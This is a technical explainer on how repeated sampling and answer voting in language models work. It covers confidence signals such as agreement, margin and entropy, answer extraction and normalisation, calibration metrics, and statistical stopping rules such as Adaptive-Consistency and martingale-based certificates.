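# Using a language model's sampled answers to decide when to stop generating: confidence signals, stopping rules and how they fail

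## The decision to stop, and what confidence means here

A language model generates text partly by chance, so it often answers the same question differently on a second run. Since 2022, developers have used this variation by asking a model the same question several times and returning the most common answer. Each repetition takes time and money, so developers need a way to limit the number. A *stopping rule* does this automatically. After each response, or after each stretch of reasoning within a response, it uses a number computed from the model's output to determine whether to generate more. The rule works well only if that number indicates whether the answer is right, and how well it does so varies greatly from case to case.

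### Why repeated runs differ

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. A different draw early in a calculation can change everything after it, including the final answer.

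Temperature controls how spread out the draws are. The software divides every score z by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities, so that token i gets probability

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A low temperature therefore tends to make repeated answers agree more, whether or not the answer they agree on is right. This is why "80% agreement" means little without the temperature.

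Providers differ in how much of this developers can adjust. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, callers can set the temperature from 0 to 2, request up to 128 responses at once, and get log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, though support differs between models. If they fix the random seed, OpenAI makes only a best effort to return identical output. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and callers of its newer Claude Fable 5.2 must leave the setting out, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Callers of these models can still ask the same question many times, but they can't use temperature to control how much the answers vary.

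### Self-consistency and its price

A *trace* is one complete sampled response, including its reasoning and final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling several traces and returning the *plurality answer*, the final answer that occurs most often. They expected correct traces to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differed, and faulty traces to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with one greedy response to 74.4% with 40 traces per question. Weighting each vote by the trace's length-adjusted probability did no better, at 74.1%.

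In the same experiments, *agreement* (the share of traces that give the plurality answer) correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Much of the later work on stopping relies on that correlation.

Self-consistency in this form uses 40 traces on every question. Wang and colleagues acknowledged the extra computation and advised starting with 5 or 10 traces, which captured most of the gain. But any fixed number is too high or too low for most questions. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) calculated that if nine of the first ten answers agree, the leading answer has a better than 99% chance of still leading after 40, so the last 30 traces would rarely change the result. Questions whose top two answers are close need many more samples. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang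 and colleagues, 2026) simulated questions with four possible answers and counted how many samples a vote-counting rule needed to identify the most likely one with 95% confidence. The rule needed an average of 72 samples when the top two answers were 40 percentage points apart, and 908 when they were 10 points apart. In theory, the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

How much extra traces improve accuracy also depends on the model and the test. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the small model Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition took 511 additional traces per question, or 100 million additional tokens. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro already solved 98% of a standard set of mathematics problems in one attempt, and 15 attempts raised that to 99.6% with about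 15 times the tokens. Loo's study was small, and it had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. The additional tokens may well be worthwhile for a 14-point gain, but they are harder to justify for 1.6 points.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the waste more directly, using two very small models and a budget of five traces. It tests a perfect version of a *gate*, which is a test that either accepts an answer at once or sends the question on for more computation. The perfect gate used the answer key to decide which questions to put to a vote. It reached between 109% and 174% of the accuracy of always voting, with 23–30% of the compute. No real gate has the answer key, so these figures are a best case. But because the gate was more accurate than always voting, the vote must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one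 on some questions.

### What another sample is worth

Deciding when to stop means weighing the resources used by generating more against the chance that more will improve the result. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formalises this trade-off. A separate reward model scores each response for quality, and the system keeps the highest-scoring response instead of taking a vote. If z is the best score after K samples and each sample carries a penalty c, the aim is to maximise the expected value of z − K·c, and the rule is to stop once the expected gain from continuing no longer exceeds c. After three initial samples, the system estimates the average and spread of the scores, and it updates both with every new response. It is more likely to continue when the spread is wide and to stop when the best score is far above the average. On competition mathematics with the model Qwen2.5-7B, this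 method used 6.5 samples on average and reached 54.0% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for a fixed 32 samples.

With votes the arithmetic changes a little. More samples are worthless unless they change the plurality answer, and a change can go in either direction. If a right answer is worth v, a further batch of m samples pays for itself when

v × [P(wrong → right) − P(right → wrong)] > m × c,

where the two probabilities are the chances that the batch turns a wrong plurality answer into the right one, or the reverse. The calculation has to cover a batch because a single sample can never overturn a lead of two votes. To put money on it: Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a trace of 5,000 tokens costs 20 cents and a batch of ten costs $2. If a right answer is worth $10, the batch has to raise the chance of being right by 20 percentage points.

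Deciding when to stop is difficult because we can use vote counts to estimate fairly well how likely the plurality answer is to change, but not whether the change would be an improvement.

### Two questions that come apart

A stopping rule may be used to judge either whether the vote has settled on the answer this model is most likely to give or whether that answer is right.

People confuse the two because on many questions they have the same answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation of why voting works, which is that a large enough vote is almost certain to be right if the model is right more than half the time. The right answer can win even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided that each wrong answer appears less often than that. The guide also lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method, but that can hold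 only where the right answer is the most common one.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and the right answer the other 30%. The plurality answer is wrong 84% of the time with 5 samples, 92% with 11, 97% with 21 and 99.6% with 41. Agreement stays around 70%, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win as samples are added. A rule that waits for a settled vote will therefore stop on this question with strong statistical evidence that the leading answer will stay ahead, even though that answer is very likely wrong.

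Drawing more samples cannot show whether the model's most likely answer is correct. The vote counts have the same statistics whether the model puts 70% probability on a right answer or a wrong one. Evidence of correctness has to come from outside the vote, for instance from checking how often answers with 70% agreement were right on past questions with known answers. The better papers are explicit about whether they address the model's preference or its correctness. Aggarwal and colleagues test whether the majority is stable. Huang and colleagues guarantee, at a chosen error rate, that their procedure returns the model's most likely answer, and add that this "need not be the correct answer". Confident wrong answers can be common. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that for one small model, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the 198 graduate-level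 science questions in the GPQA Diamond test.

### Scoring a confidence signal

A *confidence signal* is any number computed from the model's output and treated as evidence that an answer is right. Agreement is measured by comparing the final answers of several traces. Token-probability confidence is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to tokens while generating a trace, so it needs only one trace but requires access to those probabilities. Self-reported confidence is the figure a model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence.

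A signal can be good in one respect and useless in another. The table shows three invented signals for the same ten answers, six of which are correct.

| Question | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 5 | right | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
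| 7 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 8 | right | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **ECE** | | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| **Accepted accuracy, threshold 0.8** | | 75% (3 of 4) | 60% (6 of 10) | accepts none |

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size. In signal A's 0.9 bin, three out of four answers are right, so the gap is 0.15. Its other two bins, at 0.6 and 0.3, have gaps of about 0.07 and 0.03. The weighted average gives an ECE of 0.09.

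*Discrimination* is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Signal A scores the right answer higher in 13 pairs and ties in 7, so its AUROC is (13 + 3.5)/24, or 0.69. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

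Signal B ranks perfectly, since every right answer scores above every wrong one, yet it puts 90% confidence on answers that are always wrong. A gate that accepts anything above 0.8 lets all ten through. Move the threshold to 0.93 and the gate accepts the six right answers and nothing else, but only someone who has checked some answers can know that 0.90 means "wrong" here. (ECE also depends on the bins. With everything from 0.9 upward in a single bin, signal B's error drops from 0.39 to 0.33, though the signal is no better.)

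Signal C has the opposite fault. It gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy, like a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Those forecasts are correct over the year but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Signal C likewise has zero calibration error, but a gate that uses it must accept every answer or none.

*Accepted accuracy*, the share of right answers among those a gate or stopping rule accepts, is the accuracy a user sees. It should be reported with the number of accepted answers. With signal A, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the number of accepted answers from four to seven and lowers accepted accuracy from 75% to 71%. Which measure matters most depends on the job. A gate can work with a badly calibrated signal if the ranking is good and the threshold is well placed, but the cost calculation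 above needs a roughly correct probability because it multiplies that probability by a sum of money.

The table ranks answers to different questions, which is what a gate needs. Choosing among several answers to one question is a separate task, and a signal can work for the first task but not the second. Bahuguna took 64 samples for each of the 198 science questions and measured how far the probability of the chosen option exceeded that of its nearest rival. Across the whole test, a large margin was 5.9 percentage points more common among right samples than among wrong ones. Between right and wrong samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

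## Measuring agreement among sampled answers

Agreement is a simple fraction, but to compute it, software has to find the final answer in each response, rewrite the answers in a common form, decide which are the same, and count them. A mistake at any step can change the fraction even when the model's output stays the same.

### From responses to votes

Developers usually prompt the model to mark its final answer, for example with the LaTeX command \boxed{}, so that a parser can find it. The parser in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last boxed expression, because a model sometimes revises its answer partway. When the marker is missing, the parser in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) falls back on looser patterns, such as numbers or phrases that usually introduce a conclusion. Fallbacks recover answers that would otherwise be left out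 of the vote, but they can also pick up an intermediate figure instead of the answer, so developers should check a sample by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports such a check on 500 responses. The parser found an answer in 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

Normalisation removes differences in how answers are written. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, converted number formats so that 26 and 26.00 counted as one answer. Plain string comparison would count them as two, and it also fails on smaller differences. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases where a rule-based checker rejected a correct answer because of a space in "2 x" or a missing plus sign before an infinity symbol.

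Rules for grading answers are only partly suited to grouping them. *CompassVerifier* (2025) accepts an answer in different units if it converts correctly, and that rule also works for grouping. But it also accepts any one of several permitted answers, and grouping by that rule would merge answers that differ. For example, "Asia" and "Africa" are both correct answers to "Name a continent" but should count as separate votes, so a model's sampled answers to such a question can disagree even when all of them are correct.

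Grouping should also ignore the answer key, a condition that Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) call label-blind in *Which Answers Agree?*. Arana and colleagues did not meet this condition on one of their three task types, in which prompts set a constraint such as listing three colours in a given format. They grouped responses by whether they met the constraint, which was also the test of correctness. Disagreement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.963 on those tasks, compared with 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on maths. The high figure is of little use to developers, because a developer who can check the constraint automatically can pick a response that meets it without a vote.

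Logs should keep the count for every answer, including the wrong ones, because recording only "right" or "wrong" is not enough to determine how accurate a vote would be. Gui and colleagues give the example of 20 stored responses, eight of them correct, with a vote taken among nine drawn at random. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they give 12 different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time.

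### Responses without an answer

Extraction fails more often for some models and tests than for others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured failure rates for a pattern-matching parser on multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the parser failed on 97.6% of responses from the smallest EuroLLM model and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. For a small Llama-3 model, the failure rate was 5.2% on an easy test and 47.4% on a hard one.

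Suppose a model produces eight responses, three have no readable answer, and four of the other five agree. Agreement is 50% among all the responses and 80% among the readable ones. If only one response had a readable answer, agreement among readable answers would be 100%, based on a single vote. An agreement figure therefore means little without the *answer rate*, the share of responses with a readable answer, which distinguishes these cases.

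*More Accurate or More Efficient?* counts parsing failures as incorrect but records them separately from wrong answers, while *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* leaves them out of its accuracy figures. Leaving them out is risky when measuring agreement. In the second study, 47% of the parser's failures were responses with several contradictory answers, and discarding those removes some of the clearest signs of uncertainty. It is better to keep failures in the denominator, where they lower agreement and prompt more sampling. However, they should never be counted as matching one another. If the parser returns an empty string for each failure, comparing the strings directly will count the failures as a consensus.

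### Agreement, margin and entropy

Take eight responses to a question about money, with the final answers "26", "26", "26", "26.00", "$26", "26 dollars", "24" and "30". The table gives three measures before and after normalisation, and for a variant in which the two dissenting answers are both 24. The *margin* is the plurality answer's lead over the runner-up. *Entropy* measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

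H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of responses giving answer i. It is zero when all the responses agree and reaches ln 8, or 2.08, when all eight differ.

| Votes | Agreement | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw strings: 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 37.5% | 2 votes | 1.67 |
| Normalised: 6, 1, 1 | 75% | 5 votes | 0.74 |
| Variant: 6, 2 | 75% | 4 votes | 0.56 |

Normalisation alone doubles agreement here. The last two rows have the same agreement, but margin and entropy rank them in opposite orders. The 6–1–1 split is more settled by margin, because no rival has more than one vote, but less settled by entropy, because the votes fall on more answers. Margin is the natural choice for judging whether the leading answer could still lose, because the runner-up is the closest to overtaking it.

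Some papers divide entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, as *HalluScan* (2026) does, but this doesn't make the measure any finer. Five votes can split in only seven ways, so entropy takes only seven values, and the smallest above zero is 0.50, for a 4–1 split. Every threshold from 0 to 0.5 therefore accepts only unanimous answers. This is why Arana and colleagues, who drew five responses per question, found the same results for every threshold in that range. Those results don't support their conclusion that the threshold needed no careful tuning.

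### Free text and semantic entropy

Sentences rarely match word for word, so grouping them requires a judgement about meaning. The standard method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
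2. Compare each new answer with one member of each existing cluster. A second model judges whether each answer entails the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be too, given the question. If the entailment holds both ways, the answer joins the cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each cluster and rescale the totals to sum to one. Where the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, use each cluster's share of the answers.
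4. Compute the entropy over the clusters.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, all from the LLaMA 2 generation, it predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. It cannot detect errors that a model repeats consistently. For numbers and option letters, it adds nothing to ordinary counting, and Arana and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two.

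Measured agreement depends on how the answers are clustered. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method put these in separate clusters and flagged the answer as unreliable, a case of false disagreement. Clustering can also produce false agreement. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model alternated between KRAS G12C, which is correct, and KRAS G12D, which is not. A method that groups answers by similarity of text could easily merge the two because they differ by one letter. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses this general approach, joining answers whose numerical representations have a similarity above 0.75.

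McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared automatic clustering of GPT-4o-mini's answers with a person's grouping. On questions with more than one distinct answer, an entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs. One similarity-based clustering algorithm agreed on 82% at a strict cutoff and 66% at a loose one. On questions where the person judged all the answers to mean the same thing, the entailment model wrongly separated 11% of pairs, and a general-purpose language model with an entailment prompt wrongly separated 20%.

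Small samples miss rare answers, so the measured entropy tends to be too low. McCabe and colleagues correct for this in part with a formula from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they have yet to see. If n samples contain k distinct answers, of which f appeared only once, the estimated total number of distinct answers is k·n/(n − f). For the 6–1–1 split this is 3 × 8/(8 − 2), or 4, which suggests that one answer has yet to appear. With ten samples, their adjusted entropy was closer than the standard one to a 100-sample reference for all five models on all four datasets. False splits raise entropy and missing answers lower it, so the two errors can offset each other and produce a plausible value.

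### How much eight votes can show

Agreement among eight responses is an estimate of the share the model would give over unlimited runs. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. For an observed share p̂ among n samples, its 95% limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Six votes out of eight give a range of 0.41 to 0.93 for the answer's true share, so the model may give that answer almost every time or less than half the time. Thirty out of 40 is also 75%, but narrows the range to 0.60 to 0.86. Even eight out of eight is compatible with a true share of 0.68.

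The formula also assumes that someone chose the answer before counting. A vote picks the leading answer after counting, which biases agreement upwards. The bias is large when several answers are about equally likely. If a model guesses evenly between two options, each has a true share of 50%, but the leader among eight responses gets 64% on average. With four options, the true share is 25% and the leader's average is 44%.

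The number of options also limits how low agreement can be. With eight votes, the leading answer must get at least four (50%) if there are two options and at least two (25%) if there are four. On an open-ended question, it may get only one. If a model guesses at random, at least six of the eight votes will agree 29% of the time with two options, but only 1.7% of the time with four. A 75% threshold is therefore a weak test on true-or-false questions and a fairly strong one on four-way multiple choice.

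These calculations treat every response as an independent draw. *Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that traces often repeat nearly the same reasoning in different words, and it gives such groups less weight when training a model to judge its own answers. If six traces contain only two distinct lines of reasoning, the paper's default formula multiplies the group's score by (2/6)^0.1, or about 0.9. Whether to discount depends on what the vote is for. Six near-copies are weaker evidence that an answer is right than six different derivations, but they are still six valid observations of what the model tends to answer.

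### Temperature and wording

Changing the sampling temperature also changes agreement, even though the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose the three tokens in the earlier temperature example, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, are the letters of three answer options. The most probable letter gets at least six of eight votes 76% of the time at temperature 0.5, 32% at temperature 1 and 11% at temperature 2. When the model reasons before answering, the effect is harder to calculate, because temperature also changes which line of reasoning it follows.

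Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings. This is possible even if a higher temperature lowers agreement on every question, because the ranking of questions can stay the same. However, fewer questions will then pass a fixed threshold.

The prompt's wording can have the same effect. Asking in which *year* BSkyB launched its service would merge "1998" and "1 October 1998" without giving the model any new information. Asking for an amount to the nearest dollar would merge answers that differ by a few cents. Listing options in the prompt raises the minimum possible agreement. A threshold is valid only for the temperature, prompt, parser and number of samples used to set it.

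### Training a cheap score on agreement

Sampling many answers to every new question takes a lot of compute. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) do this sampling in advance, on questions without known answers, and use it to train a confidence score that needs only one response to each new question.

One method is to draw two responses to each training question and record whether the answers match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but the chance of a match equals the share of runs in which the model would repeat the first answer, so the average over many questions is informative. Suppose 50 questions have a raw confidence score near 0.9 and the two answers match on 35 of them. The system then reports 70% for new answers with that score. It converts raw scores to percentages using isotonic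 regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the raw score rises. The raw score can be the token probabilities, or the output of a small classifier that learns to predict matches from the model's internal state.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on two maths datasets and six of those models on three question-answering datasets. They left the other three models out of question answering because these didn't follow the answer format reliably enough for their answers to be extracted. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, 400 of them for training. The table gives averages over all 36 combinations of model and dataset.

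| Confidence signal | Responses per new question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, unadjusted | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, adjusted by binary agreement | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Classifier trained on binary agreement | 1 | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| Classifier trained on correctness labels | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

The method cuts calibration error by more than half without any labels, but it improves discrimination much less. Actual agreement with 100 samples ranks right answers above wrong ones far better than the trained score does, so the trained score is better for estimating how many answers in a group are right than for identifying which ones. Training the classifier on five responses per question instead of two raised its AUROC only to 0.708. The adjustment can also fail to transfer. When the researchers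 trained on one maths dataset and tested on the other, the adjusted token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the unadjusted ones and 0.095 for the classifier.

Zollo and colleagues prove that, for new questions of the same kind, the calibration error shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The guarantee is weak at practical sizes, since halving the bound takes roughly 64 times as many questions. It also covers only calibration to agreement. Calibration error relative to correctness can be larger by as much as agreement and correctness differ, and adding unlabelled questions does not reduce that difference. On the question-answering datasets, agreement measured with 100 samples still had a calibration error of 0.144, compared with 0.037 on maths.

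## Stopping when enough samples agree

A stopping rule only has to establish whether the leading answer would stay in front if sampling continued. It doesn't need a precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer, which eight responses rarely provide. Count-based rules use only the number of votes for each answer, so they work with any model that a developer can query repeatedly.

Curtailment is the most cautious of these rules, and *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) lists it among the vote-based rules for a problem in sensing. A developer plans a fixed number of responses and stops once the remaining ones can't change the result. With 40 planned responses, 21 identical answers are enough to stop. The result always matches the full vote, but curtailment can't save more than half of the planned responses. With any rule that stops sooner, there is some chance that further responses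 would have changed the answer.

### Adaptive-Consistency

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the rule that most later papers use as their baseline, and named it Adaptive-Consistency. After each response, it takes the vote counts of the two leading answers, v₁ and v₂. Let θ be the leader's true share of the responses that give one of these two answers. Before any votes come in, the rule treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The votes turn this flat starting assumption (the *prior*) into an updated distribution (the *posterior*), which here is a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. The probability that the leader is really ahead is the part of that distribution above one half:

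P(θ > ½) = ∫ from ½ to 1 of θ^v₁ (1 − θ)^v₂ dθ, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1.

Sampling stops when this probability passes 0.95, or when it reaches a limit such as 40 responses.

This probability is easy to calculate by hand, because the chance that the leader is *not* ahead equals the chance of getting more than v₁ heads in v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. After four votes to none, that is the chance of five heads in five tosses, or 1/32, so the probability that the leader is ahead is about 0.969.

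| Votes | Probability that the leader is ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.9375 | continue |
| 4–0 | 0.969 | stop |
| 5–1 | 0.9375 | continue |
| 6–1 | 0.965 | stop |
| 7–2 | 0.945 | continue |
| 8–2 | 0.967 | stop |
| 9–3 | 0.954 | stop |

Votes for answers ranked third or lower have no effect. A 6–1–1–1–1 split and a 6–4 split both have 60% agreement, but the rule stops on the first, at 0.965, and continues on the second, at 0.73. Aggarwal and colleagues derived a version that covers all the answers, using a Dirichlet distribution (the Beta distribution's extension to more than two outcomes). It performed about as well but took much longer to compute.

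The rule was tested on 17 reasoning and coding datasets with models from 2023 and earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo used an average of 10 responses instead of 40, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model whose votes were presumably more divided, needed an average of 21.7 responses.

How quickly the rule stops depends only on how the model's answers are distributed, not on whether the most common answer is right. If an answer has a 70% share, the first four draws all return it 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If a single other answer has the remaining 30%, the rule stops on the 70% answer within 12 draws in 57% of runs, and within 40 draws in 91%.

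### Agreement within a window

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, proposed a rule that needs no probability calculation. Their Early-Stopping Self-Consistency draws responses in small batches, or windows, and stops as soon as every answer in one window is the same. If that never happens, the method takes an ordinary vote over all the responses. The windows held eight responses on the competition problems of the MATH dataset and five elsewhere. Software can request a whole window at once, which shortens the wait, but an easy question uses five responses where Adaptive-Consistency would stop at four.

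With GPT-4, the rule used an average of 8.0 of a possible 40 responses on GSM8K and 42.4 of 64 on MATH, with the same accuracy as the full vote on both. With the much weaker Llama-2 7B, it used 62.5 of 64 on MATH, so it saved almost no responses on questions where the model kept changing its answer.

Li and colleagues argue that stopping early rarely changes the result. An answer that isn't the most likely one has a share of at most one half, so the chance that it fills a given window of eight samples is at most (½)⁸, or 0.4%. They use a normal approximation, which gives a slightly low figure of 0.2%. But this bound covers only one window, and a run can contain eight windows. Suppose two answers have shares of 55% and 45%. The less likely one has a 1.8% chance of filling any given window of five samples. Over eight such windows, the chance that it is the first to fill one is 11.7%.

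### Using past answer frequencies

Adaptive-Consistency uses the same flat prior for a simple arithmetic problem as for an olympiad problem. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) replaces it with a prior based on the same model's answers to similar questions. This prior lists the answers' shares in descending order, for example 50% for the most common answer and 20% for the next, without specifying which answer has which share.

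The benefit is easiest to see with only two possible answers. If the more likely one has share p and the permitted error is δ, the rule stops once the leader is ahead by

ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

votes, rounded up. At 95% confidence, a lead of two is enough if the model is known to split 90–10 on such questions. A 70–30 split calls for a lead of four, and a 60–40 split for a lead of eight.

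With more answers, the exact calculation has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the listed shares, and the number of ways grows factorially. Huang, Ma and Zhou therefore track three counts: the leader's votes, the runner-up's votes and all the others combined. They prove that when the shares p₁, p₂ and so on are known, this loses nothing in the limit of very small permitted error. The expected number of responses approaches

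ln(1/δ) / [(p₁ − p₂) ln(p₁/p₂)],

the same as for the exact calculation. For the best rule with no prior, the denominator is p₁ ln(2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ ln(2p₂/(p₁ + p₂)), which is smaller. With shares of 50% and 20%, going without the prior costs about four times as many responses in this limit.

In practice nobody knows each answer's share of the responses to a new question, so the prior is a collection of lists of shares from earlier questions. A rule that uses three counts still beats the best prior-free rule in the limit, though it no longer always matches the exact calculation. Tracking only the leader's count can fail badly. For example, if the top two shares might be either 51% and 10% or 49% and 48%, a leader with about half the votes fits both lists, and telling them apart without the runner-up's count takes hundreds of responses.

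Adaptive-Consistency's success rate can be far from its threshold, as a simulation with eight possible answers shows. The most likely answer had a probability of 50% and the next 20%. With the threshold at 0.95, Adaptive-Consistency found the most likely answer in 99.5% of runs and used 24.6 responses on average. The three-count rule, which had the correct prior, found it in 96.4% of runs and used 12.4 responses. With the threshold at 0.7, Adaptive-Consistency stopped after one response, because a 1–0 vote gives 0.75, and found the most likely answer in only 50.4% of runs.

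The method needs past data from similar questions. In a new domain, it reverts to a rule that doesn't use a prior. Huang, Ma and Zhou do not determine how a biased estimate of the prior would affect their guarantees.

### Looking after every response

If the rule stops when the posterior probability reaches 0.95, and the questions follow the prior, the leader is the more likely answer in at least 95% of the cases where the rule stops. Checking after every response doesn't change this, because the posterior already accounts for all the votes so far. But the 95% is an average over questions, and the rule can do much worse on a particular question.

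When a model gives one answer to a question 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, Adaptive-Consistency has stopped on the less likely answer by the fourth response in 4.1% of runs, by the seventh in 5.9% and by the fortieth in 10.9%. The rate rises because each extra check gives a lucky streak another chance to pass the threshold. The rule stops within 40 responses in 48% of runs, and 23% of those stops are on the less likely answer. If the two answers are exactly tied, it still declares a leader in 42% of runs. Under a flat prior, only a tenth of questions fall between 45–55 and 55–45, but such close questions may make up a large part of a hard test.

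A stopping rule can meet an average confidence target without taking a vote. Huang, Ma and Zhou ran their rule on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, using a prior learned from other questions. At 95% confidence, the rule stopped after one response on every question for Qwen-2.5-72B, because a single response gave the model's most likely answer 95.3% of the time. The rule met its target on average, but the few questions on which the model's answers varied got no extra responses.

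### Tests that allow repeated looks

Statisticians can limit the error on each question no matter how often someone checks the votes. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) sets out the underlying theory, which is easiest to follow as a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and names a candidate answer and a rival. Before each response, the bettor stakes a fraction λ of the money on the candidate. The money is multiplied by 1 + λ if the response gives the candidate and by 1 − λ if it gives the rival. Any other answer leaves it unchanged.

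When the candidate is no more likely than the rival, these bets can't make money on average. Ville's inequality (1939) then caps the chance of *ever* reaching $1/ε at ε, so the target for a 5% error rate is $20. Because this bound covers the whole run, a developer can check after every response and stop whenever the money reaches the target. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

This protection requires more votes. If the bettor stakes half the money each time, seven votes to none bring the total to $17.09 and an eighth brings it to $25.63, so the test stops at 8–0, compared with 4–0 for Adaptive-Consistency. If the rival gets one vote, the test stops at 10–1, compared with 6–1 for Adaptive-Consistency. The bettor also has to name the candidate before seeing the response, since a bet placed afterwards would always win.

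Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, built the Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC) this way. Before each response, MMC places two bets, one on the current leader against the runner-up and one on the leader against all the remaining answers combined. It stops when both have reached $1/ε, which is $20 at the 5% level. MMC averages the winnings over a range of stakes instead of choosing one. If the average gives equal weight to every stake from nothing to everything, six correct predictions in a row turn $1 into $18.14 and seven turn it into $31.88. The first response only identifies a leader, so a unanimous vote takes eight responses at the 5% level.

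MMC assumes that the responses are independent and that one answer is strictly the most likely. The expected number of responses is roughly

2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε).

For shares of 50% and 20% and a 5% error rate, this is 47 responses, and for shares of 45% and 35% it is 479. The dependence on the squared gap comes from voting itself, not from this test. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that, on some questions, a plurality vote over fewer than about 1/gap² responses misses the most likely answer with at least a fixed probability.

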